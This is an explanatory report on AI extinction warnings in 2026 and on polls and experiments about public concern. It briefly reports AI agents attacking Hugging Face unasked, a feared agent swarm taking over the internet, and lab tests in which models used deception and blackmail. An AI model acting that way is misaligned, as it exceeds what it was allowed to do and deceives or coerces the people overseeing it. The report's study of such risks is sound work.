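# AI extinction warnings: where public concern comes from, and how the risk compares with nuclear and biological weapons

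## The two questions and the terms needed to answer them

For several years, people who build artificial intelligence have warned publicly that it could kill every human being. Many members of the public say they worry about this too. The warnings have prompted two arguments. One is about whether the leaders of AI companies created the public's worry or people would feel it anyway. The other is about how the danger compares with dangers that exist without AI, above all nuclear war and pandemics. Both arguments reached a far larger audience in September 2026.

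### The warnings

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, first at Anthropic's rival OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" in posts on X, which CBS News quoted in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Superintelligence means an AI more capable than any human, and it remains theoretical. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, in International Business Times, quotes more of the thread, including the line "No other human activity poses this level of danger", which implicitly compares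 AI with nuclear weapons and pathogens.

Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, backed Coxon the next day. Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express pointed out in *AI could kill all humans* that the figure is his own, not the company's. Both men were talking about future systems. Hubinger called the risk from current models low, and Coxon told CNN that there was none for now. Hubinger did not explain in detail how AI would kill everyone, according to Vesti.bg's *Шансът ИИ да убие хората е над 10%*, a Bulgarian report that relayed the BBC's coverage.

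That Saturday Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that worse would follow if nobody built the necessary safeguards. Damage on that scale would fall far short of extinction, so evidence that AI could cause it is not evidence that AI could cause extinction. He wanted outside evaluators inside each company, then limits on pace agreed among companies in democracies, then an international arrangement. Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step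 Plan* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call.

Critics replied that the warnings were a sales pitch. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist and UN adviser on AI, suggested to the BBC that the messaging might partly be "PR and marketing" (PinkNews, *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed in June to sell shares to the public (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*). In October Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, told a conference in New Delhi that companies talk up the danger for publicity, investment and favourable regulation. NDTV Profit (2026) reported his speech alongside the views of Donald Trump, who had called the fear a "hoax", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called such warnings "made up".

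The comparison of AI with nuclear war and disease dates back to at least 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. The *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but no leader of Meta did. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computing, also signed. Some signatories knew more about the risks AI was being compared with, among them Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

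The sentence commits its signatories to less than most people remember. They ranked priorities and gave no probabilities, so a person could sign it while thinking extinction by AI was much less likely than nuclear war. The sentence also names an outcome for AI (extinction) but only events for the other risks, and it doesn't specify how many people a pandemic or a nuclear war would have to kill. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, with a headline that put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the full headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published the same day, the Los Angeles Times asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, three years before either company filed to go public.

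### Cause, sincerity and truth

People who argue about the warnings tend to treat three questions as one: what makes the public worry, whether the speakers believe what they say, and whether they are right. The first is about audiences, and the second is about the speakers, for example whether Hubinger means what he wrote. The third, whether AI will kill everyone, depends on machines and institutions that mostly do not exist yet. Warnings like Hubinger's affect that outcome only by changing what people do.

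The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by where it, or the belief in it, came from. Suppose a roofer who wants the job tells a householder that her roof is about to fail. Even if he is lying and never went up to look, the roof may be about to fail. The fallacy can also lead people to accept a claim because of its source, as often happens in this debate. Someone who gives up money to issue a warning has shown that he believes it, but brave and sincere people have been wrong about the end of the world before.

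The size of the public reaction is a poor guide to whether a warning is true. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's posts with earlier resignations on similar grounds. Jan Leike's farewell to OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's to Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly a million in two days. Coxon's posts drew 142 million, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. That is more than twenty times as many as Leike's, though nobody thinks his evidence was that much better. Lichtenberg attributed much of the difference to timing, since public opinion had already turned against the industry over its data centres. He also cited the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can start from a true claim as easily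 as from a false one, so even conclusive proof that publicity caused the public's worry would not change how large the danger is.

The separation also works in practice. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto listed readings of Amodei's essay that ranged from a ploy before the share sale to a proposal that was far too timid. He then took Amodei at his word, because he could find flaws in the plan without doubting Amodei's sincerity.

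### How much a speaker's word is worth

Motive still matters when a claim rests on somebody's word alone. Most people cannot inspect an unreleased model. They have to decide how far to trust those who can, and a speaker's interest changes the value of bare testimony. Probability theory supplies the rule:

odds after the warning = odds before it × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

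To illustrate, suppose a listener thinks there is a 1% chance that the danger is real. If she believes an expert with nothing to gain is ten times as likely to give a warning if the danger is real as if it isn't, his warning should raise her estimate to about 9%. If the speaker profits from the warning whether or not the danger is real, that ratio might fall to 1.5, and her estimate should rise only to about 1.5%. At a ratio of 1, it should stay at 1%. A speaker's financial interest can therefore make a warning uninformative, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Her estimate should fall below 1% only if she has reason to think companies are more likely to issue warnings when the danger isn't real. Critics who argue that the warnings are false because companies profit from them rarely give such a reason.

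The discount is hard to apply to Coxon. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with lives seems unlikely to raise its price. On balance, his warning is harder to explain as marketing than one from a serving executive, so it deserves more weight. In the same BBC interview, Hall urged investors not to put money into a company with such values, according to Vesti.bg. If that reaction is typical, the marketing theory is less plausible, because such warnings would drive investors away.

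The warnings should also be discounted for the limits of the speakers' expertise. Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that listeners who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science take it for an expert estimate, when nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. His objection seems right about the number, but it does less damage to the warning as a whole, because staff at the laboratories know things that outsiders don't. They work with new models weeks before release, as Axios pointed out, and see early training data on later ones. This helps them judge what next year's systems will be able to do, but it helps much less in judging whether such systems would kill everybody, which also depends on defences, governments and luck.

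The same rules apply to people who dismiss the danger. Huang's company sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, so his word also deserves less weight. But there is no need to weigh a speaker's motives once the speaker gives reasons that others can check. Amodei's proposal to give evaluators employee-like access would let outsiders test some of what companies now merely assert, which would be useful whatever his reasons for proposing it.

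### Terms

Much of the disagreement over size comes from people who use one word for different things. The definitions below keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | The probability that a given cause kills every human being within a stated period | Hubinger's figure is one: AI, everyone, ten years, more than 10%. |
| Existential risk | Extinction risk plus the risk of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects | Everyone survives, but AI systems hold all power for good and people never get it back. |
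| Catastrophe | An event that kills a large share of humanity without ending it | A new virus kills one person in ten. |
| Misuse | Harm done by people who use AI as a tool | A terrorist group uses a chatbot to plan an attack with a pathogen. |
| Loss of control | Harm done by AI systems acting against the wishes of those who run them | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when nobody had told them to. |
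| Baseline risk | The risk that would exist without the AI system or development in question | A false alarm could have started a nuclear war long before anyone built a chatbot. |
| Marginal risk | The risk with the AI system minus the baseline risk | If the chance of an engineered pandemic is 2% without AI and 3% with it, the marginal risk is one percentage point. |
| Expected cost | The probability of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over the possible losses | A 10% chance of a million deaths plus a 1% chance of 100 million comes to 1.1 million deaths. |

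Catastrophe and extinction are easy to confuse, but the difference between them is very large. An event that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive, roughly the population of Germany. An argument that a virus, a war or an AI could kill billions is therefore only part of an argument that it could kill everyone.

Misuse and loss of control need separate treatment partly because their baselines differ. People could start pandemics before AI existed, so the marginal risk from misuse is only the increase that AI causes. Loss of control over AI is impossible without AI, so all of that risk is marginal. The baseline for a single new model is different, because it includes the risk from models already in use. Marginal risk can also be negative. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that others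 build carelessly or use maliciously. If he is right, some systems will reduce risk overall.

In the same essay, published in November, Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A probability is therefore incomplete unless its author says what they assume developers and governments will do. In his sentence, Hubinger gives a cause, an outcome and a period but does not specify whether companies slow down.

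People fight so hard over these figures because even a small probability of extinction implies a large number of expected deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. If the probability were a hundred times lower, at 0.1%, the figure would still be 8 million. A sceptic who thinks Hubinger is wildly wrong could therefore still be left with a number that would dominate most public budgets. Deciding whether such numbers should determine policy is harder than calculating them.

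### Which evidence answers which question

Polls can show how many people worry and when they began to, but they are weak evidence of why, because warnings usually coincide with other news. In the summer of 2026, for example, hacks, lost jobs and electricity bills were all in the news. The timing of a poll can still rule out some causes. When the Center for AI Safety announced its statement in May 2023, its press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans already thought AI was a threat to humanity's future, so the statement cannot have caused that result. Experiments give better evidence of causation. Researchers show a warning to a random half of their subjects and compare the two halves afterwards, though the setting is artificial and the follow-up is usually short.

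The best evidence of whether executives are sincere is the public record: what they said before they had anything to sell, what they gave up, and whether their conduct matches their words. This record can make bad faith more or less likely but seldom proves it.

The truth of the claim is the hardest to establish, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. For nuclear war and pandemics, historical records and physical models help establish the baseline. Trials that give some people an AI system and others only a search engine can measure part of the marginal risk from misuse. For loss of control, the evidence includes real incidents and laboratory tests, such as those at Anthropic in which models used deception and blackmail in simulated settings. Financial Express rightly warned against reading such tests as proof of an immediate extinction threat. It takes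 a long chain of argument to get from such incidents to the death of everyone, and experts and people with good forecasting records try to estimate how likely that outcome is. Decision theory and economic models take these probabilities as given and use them to calculate what a society should pay to reduce the risk, so an error in the forecast carries over into the advice.

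## Polls: when people began to worry, and how much

Pollsters can show when people began to worry about something only if they ask about it in the same words for years, and they have seldom done this for AI. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics on social questions, says comparable opinion data on AI is rare. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov, which surveys members of its own online panel and weights the answers to match the country's population. Since spring 2023 it has asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

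### The extinction question since 2023

YouGov (2023) first asked a very large sample the question on 3 April 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share fell to 43% when YouGov (2023) asked again that November, and to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then found that it rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June.

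| Interviews | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 18 February–1 March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | 41% (about "a technology", not AI) |
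| Online by 15 September 2026 | By ideology | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

Some of these changes are too small to trust. A sample of about 1,100 has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the difference between two such samples is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. The 6-point rise in spring 2025 barely exceeds that. The 10-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 is well above its own margin, so Americans seem to have become less worried about extinction over that year and a half, while the industry grew enormously.

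Neither row for 2026 is directly comparable with the earlier ones. In February YouGov asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, so some respondents may have been thinking of bombs or engineered viruses. In September it compared ideological groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now among liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and concern in other groups didn't change, that 19-point rise would add about 5 points to the national figure, bringing it to near 50%, a little above its April 2023 level. The September interviews may have taken place just before or just after Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September. This uncertainty matters because that week is the most important one for the argument about causes.

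YouGov began asking too late to show when the worry began. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) goes back to 2021, but its question is milder. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, 37% said they were more concerned, and in 2022 38% did. The figure jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew Research Center (2026) took the latest reading on 22–28 June 2026, in a survey of 3,488 adults. Over the same five years, the share who felt more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%.

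More than a third of Americans leaned towards worry about AI before ChatGPT existed. Pew's question doesn't mention extinction, though, and these people may have been thinking about jobs or privacy. Pew's figure held steady through 2024 while YouGov's figure for concern about extinction fell by 10 points, so unease about AI in daily life and fear of extinction can change separately. In YouGov's March 2025 survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 47% chose "concerned" to describe how they felt about advances in AI, 10 points more than were concerned about extinction.

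### What people agree to when they say they are concerned

The headline figures of September 2026, 63% from Politico and 73% from Quinnipiac, were far higher than any in YouGov's national series. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took Politico's figure as a sign that most Americans believed AI leaders' claims, but the figure doesn't show where people got the idea. The word "terrified" in the title also overstates the result.

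Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added the three together and wrote that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day", which Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quoted. Two-fifths of that total chose "moderate", which might mean a 2% chance to one person and a 40% chance to another. Without them the figure is 37%. The 17% are harder to explain as people repeating the industry's warnings, because "almost certainly" is a much stronger claim than Hubinger's "more than 10%".

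Quinnipiac's wording was easier to agree with. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A threat may never be carried out, and "could potentially" weakens the claim further. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) used even milder wording. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for it on 16–18 September, and most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which could mean injuring a single person.

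A question about likelihood gets a much lower figure. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The gap between 27% and 73% should not be put down to wording alone, because The Argument's poll came before July's attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September.

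Two polls taken within days of each other in April 2023 allow a fairer comparison. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that set out to replicate and extend YouGov's poll, asked 2,444 adults on 14 April how likely AI was to cause extinction within a stated period. An estimated 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. Even the 50-year figure is less than half the 46% who told YouGov that month that they were concerned about extinction from AI.

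That gap makes sense. People can be concerned about something because it is likely or because it would be terrible. Parents worry about a child drowning in a neighbour's pool even though they know it probably won't happen. Likewise, even a 1% chance of extinction would justify a good deal of concern. People can also think something is likely without being concerned. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov found that 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

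In that poll, 44% called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely, twice the figure Rethink Priorities got for extinction within 50 years. The polls used similar terms, "somewhat likely" and "moderately likely", but a vaguer scale with no end date evidently led many more people to call extinction likely. The share of Americans said to "believe AI will kill everyone" therefore depends heavily on the answer options, and a writer could report anything from 9% to 63%.

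Naming a danger also seems to produce some of the concern. In the same survey, YouGov asked about the end of the human race before naming any cause, and 43% were concerned. When it later named nuclear weapons as the cause, 66% were. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race is concerned about it ending. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a specific event as more probable than a general one that includes it.

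Critics had complained that YouGov's first poll primed people with earlier questions that asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". The second poll dropped the question about intelligence, moved the one about risks later, let people say extinction by AI was impossible (10% did) and placed AI among eight other threats. Again, 46% said they were concerned. This is good evidence that the order of the questions did not produce the result, though both polls used the ambiguous word "concerned".

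YouGov also tested three wordings of a question about pausing some AI development for six months, giving each to a random third of the sample. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it cited more than 1,000 technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60% when it cited both the leaders and their critics. With about 330 people per version, a 4-point gap could easily be chance. Citing the leaders therefore made no clear difference to support, though the test used only a single sentence and respondents may already have heard about the letter.

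### AI beside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

In polls that list several threats, AI comes well below the dangers that industry leaders compare it with. In April 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about each of nine threats. In August 2025, for *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction.

| Threat | At least somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Chose it as a likely cause, August 2025 |
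|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Asteroid or meteor | 37% | 22% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |

AI came fifth both times, and in 2023 world war, at 66%, was also ahead of it. The gap between AI and nuclear war looks much larger when people can choose only three threats, because otherwise they can say they are concerned about every one. In the 2023 survey, one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine threats, including alien invasion. When people could pick only three, AI was level with volcanoes and tsunamis at 15%. AI also ranked low in Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, at around 4%, below all four of the other specific threats it asked about.

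Party affects some of these rankings much more than others. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose climate change, while about the same share of each party chose nuclear war. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose AI (18% against 12%), perhaps because so many Democrats had used one of their picks on climate change. In 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those 65 and over, while concern about nuclear weapons did not differ by age.

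These rankings measure fear and provide little information about the dangers themselves, as the roughly one-fifth of Americans who picked a meteor suggests. They do show that the public had not adopted the industry's comparison by the summer of 2025, two years after the *Statement on AI Risk*. Nobody has repeated the question since the events of 2026, so it is not known whether they have moved AI up the list.

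### Worry without priority

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person thinks important, as distinct from whether it worries them when asked. Far more people worry about AI than rank it as a top issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. According to Jain's summary, 25% of voters think humanity could go extinct but don't rank AI as important.

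If 27% of voters expect extinction and 25% expect it without ranking AI highly, only about 2% both expect it and rank AI highly. That is about 7% of those who expect extinction, compared with 6% of all voters. Rounding could shift this a little, but expecting extinction seems to make voters only slightly more likely to treat AI as a priority. This suggests that most of them don't believe in extinction the way they believe a mortgage payment is due.

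Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see an effect in their own lives, after which opinion can move quickly. His precedent is the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in America. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but they gave little sign beforehand of how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022. His explanation seems plausible, and it would also explain why people support almost any precaution a pollster offers. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI developers even if they slowed development. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a precaution, but when they can pick only two issues, AI has to compete with prices, health care and everything else, and in early June it lost. The hacks and the warnings came later, so the 6% figure may be out of date.

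### What the claim about leaders predicts

If industry leaders are the main cause of public worry about AI, worry should be low before their warnings, rise after them, rise most after the most prominent ones, and fade when the warnings die down. It should also be mostly about extinction, since a warning about extinction gives people no reason to object to other effects of AI, such as its effect on schoolwork. The table lists the main warnings and one incident, with the nearest poll results before and after each on the same question.

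| Warning or incident | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023: open letter asks for a six-month pause | Pew, more concerned than excited | 38% (2022) | 52% (2023) |
| May 2023: one-sentence statement on extinction | YouGov, end of the human race | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (November 2023) |
| May 2024: Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | YouGov, end of the human race | 43% (November 2023) | 36% (late 2024) |
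| July 2026: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; September 2026: Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei | Quinnipiac, more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (late September 2026) |

Only the first row fits the claim, and it also covers ChatGPT's first months, when tens of millions of people tried a capable chatbot for themselves. The May 2023 statement fits the claim least. It was explicitly about extinction and had more eminent signatories than any earlier warning, yet the share of people concerned about extinction was slightly lower six months later and lower still a year after that. However, the 46% from April 2023 is not a clean baseline, because the open letter had come out shortly before.

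Concern about extinction rose clearly only once in YouGov's series before 2026, from 37% to 43% in the spring of 2025, without a joint statement from industry leaders like the one in 2023. Other opinions of AI became more negative around the same time. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Between March and June, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity each rose by 5 points. The rise in concern about extinction looks like part of this general shift. However, about 35% of workers were concerned about losing their own jobs to AI in June 2025, the same as in July 2023.

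Later polls found concerns about AI that don't depend on a theory of superintelligence. In March 2026, 70% of the 1,397 adults surveyed for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. The poll also found that 65% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, most of them because of electricity costs and water use. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also found that worry about job losses was rising.

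### Before and after September 2026

Quinnipiac asked the same question three times, which makes its polls the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the September warnings. In April 2025, 44% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That rose to 55% in March 2026, six months before Coxon resigned. In late September, after he, Hubinger and Amodei had been in the news for weeks, it was 53%. The 11-point rise therefore came before the September warnings, and the 2-point drop since March is well within the margin of error.

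This is limited evidence, because the question is about daily life, and a person could come to fear human extinction in September and still find chatbots useful at work. Quinnipiac reported its 73% on human survival without an earlier figure for comparison. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey of 18–21 September, suggests that September did have an effect. On balance, the leaders may well have raised fears of extinction that month, but the country had already turned against AI for other reasons.

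Surveying the same people twice measures change more reliably than surveying two separate samples. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,241 adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The share who expected AI to affect the United States badly over ten years went from 42% to 39%, which was not a significant change. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Opinion about AI can therefore change quickly, but in the first half of 2026 it changed on local issues such as power lines and water rather than on the technology's long-run effects. The survey had no question about extinction, and it ended before the September warnings.

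### Who moved, and whom they trust

Liberals and conservatives have heard much the same warnings since 2023, but only liberals have become more worried, which is hard to explain if industry leaders' warnings raised concern directly. Political leaders could explain the difference better. Donald Trump called the fear a hoax, while Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. People often use statements by prominent figures, known as elite cues, as a shortcut in forming opinions, and most take these cues from their own side. This may not be the full explanation, since liberals may simply distrust a technology whose owners they associate with Trump.

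The apparent size of the political gap also depends on the question. In YouGov's survey of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, while CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow party. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reported little difference between the parties in Politico's poll, where 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding Blaze Media's figures for significant and moderate risk brings the totals to 61% on the right and 72% on the left, so some of the apparent consensus comes from looking only at the most extreme answer.

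People who follow AI closely hear more of the warnings and worry more, which fits the claim about leaders rather better. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, compared with 36% nationally. But these people also differ from everyone else in other ways, such as being younger and having seen for themselves what the tools can do.

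Many Americans evidently share AI company leaders' concern about human survival despite distrusting those leaders, so low trust does not necessarily prevent the leaders from influencing opinion. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. If 73% are concerned about human survival and 74% distrust the leaders, at least 47% must do both, since the two groups add up to 147% of the population.

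People might take AI leaders' warnings seriously even if they distrust those leaders. They may believe a damaging admission from someone whose promises they doubt, as when a tobacco company admits that cigarettes kill. Distrust may also cause worry, because a dangerous machine is more frightening when people think those who control it are reckless. Low trust is therefore poor evidence that the warnings had no effect, though it suggests that any effect doesn't come from admiration for Sam Altman or Dario Amodei.

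The public's fears differ a little from the September warnings. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei wrote mainly about AI systems that escape control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents. CBS News found the same order. If people were only repeating the leaders, they would probably have put the agents first, but this is weak evidence because the leaders have also warned about misuse.

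Polls from outside the United States don't yet help much to explain what causes public concern. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 and over in April 2026, five months before Coxon's posts. In that survey, 41% already said they were afraid of AI and nearly half said they would rather avoid it, while 24% thought it positive for humanity. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the September warnings and reported rising worry, which fits the claim about leaders. But Britons read the same posts on the same sites as Americans, so a country where few people had heard the warnings would make a much better comparison.

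### Why the dates cannot isolate a cause

Even if worry had risen after every warning in the table, it would be hard to show that the warnings caused the rise. The share of concerned Americans rose by 14 points between Pew's 2022 and 2023 polls. ChatGPT's first months of mass use, the open letter and the statement on extinction all came between those polls, so the data can't separate their effects.

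The failures are inconclusive for the same reason. To establish a cause, we would need to know what Americans would have thought without the warnings, and polls can't show that when everyone polled has lived through the same news. Concern about extinction was 3 points lower in November 2023 than in April, but without the statement it might have been 8 points lower. Long gaps between polls also hide short-lived effects. YouGov's polls of November 2023 and late 2024 were a year apart, so a three-week rise in concern between them would not appear in either.

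Public worry can also lead to more warnings and more coverage of them. Editors give space to a resignation when readers already care about the subject, as they did by the time Coxon left. An executive may find it easier to call for a slowdown once most of his customers want one. Either effect would make warnings and worry rise together even if the warnings persuaded no one.

The events of 2026 make it even harder to tell whether warnings or incidents caused people's concern, because the warnings were partly about the incidents. Someone who began to worry after reading Amodei's essay learned about the attack on Hugging Face and his opinion of it at the same time, and may not know which of them worried her. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to randomly assign what people read.

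## Experiments: whether warnings change minds, and whose do

Random assignment avoids the problem with the polls, because everyone in the study has lived through the same news but only some, chosen at random, read the warning. With enough people, the two groups will also contain similar shares of worriers, sceptics and heavy ChatGPT users. If those who read the warning end up more worried than the rest, by more than chance would explain, the warning caused the difference.

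A warning can change minds through its content (the message) or through the person who gives it (the messenger). When Evan Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, some readers may have responded to the idea and others to the fact that a senior Anthropic employee held it. Experiments can separate the two effects by attributing the same words to different people. The results would help test the claim that industry leaders created the public's worry. If an unsigned headline worries people as much as a chief executive's warning does, leaders matter mainly because they generate headlines. Most experiments so far have varied only the message.

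### What extinction headlines do

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported the largest test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Respondents then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

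The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The last column gives roughly the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of things the researchers tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
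| AI's capability of causing existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
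| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Warnings do change minds a little. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is what you would get if 28 people in every 100 moved up one step and the rest stayed put. The effect appeared in both experiments that used the five-point scale, which makes a fluke unlikely. On the ten-point scale it was weaker, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and even if none of the effects existed, 69 tests would still produce three or four "significant" results.

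It is less clear what these people had come to believe. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and the researchers later suspected that it mixed up likelihood and impact. A person can decide that AI is capable of ending humanity without expecting it to do so.

The control group read no headlines in the study, but by 2024 its members had lived through a year of warnings, including the *Statement on AI Risk*. The experiment therefore measured only what five more headlines add. If the first warnings people heard had the largest effect, the experiment underestimates the total effect of the warnings.

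### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics object to the extinction warnings mainly because they think talk of a speculative catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. They say this suits the companies responsible. If individual readers respond this way, the extinction headlines should have lowered their ratings of present harms.

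A few extinction headlines are unlikely to make readers care much less about present harms. Six of the table's seven estimates for present harms are positive, including the only one that survives the correction. The exception is the second experiment, in which extinction headlines cut the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result gave the critics some support, but it just missed the threshold, and the larger third experiment found a small change in the other direction.

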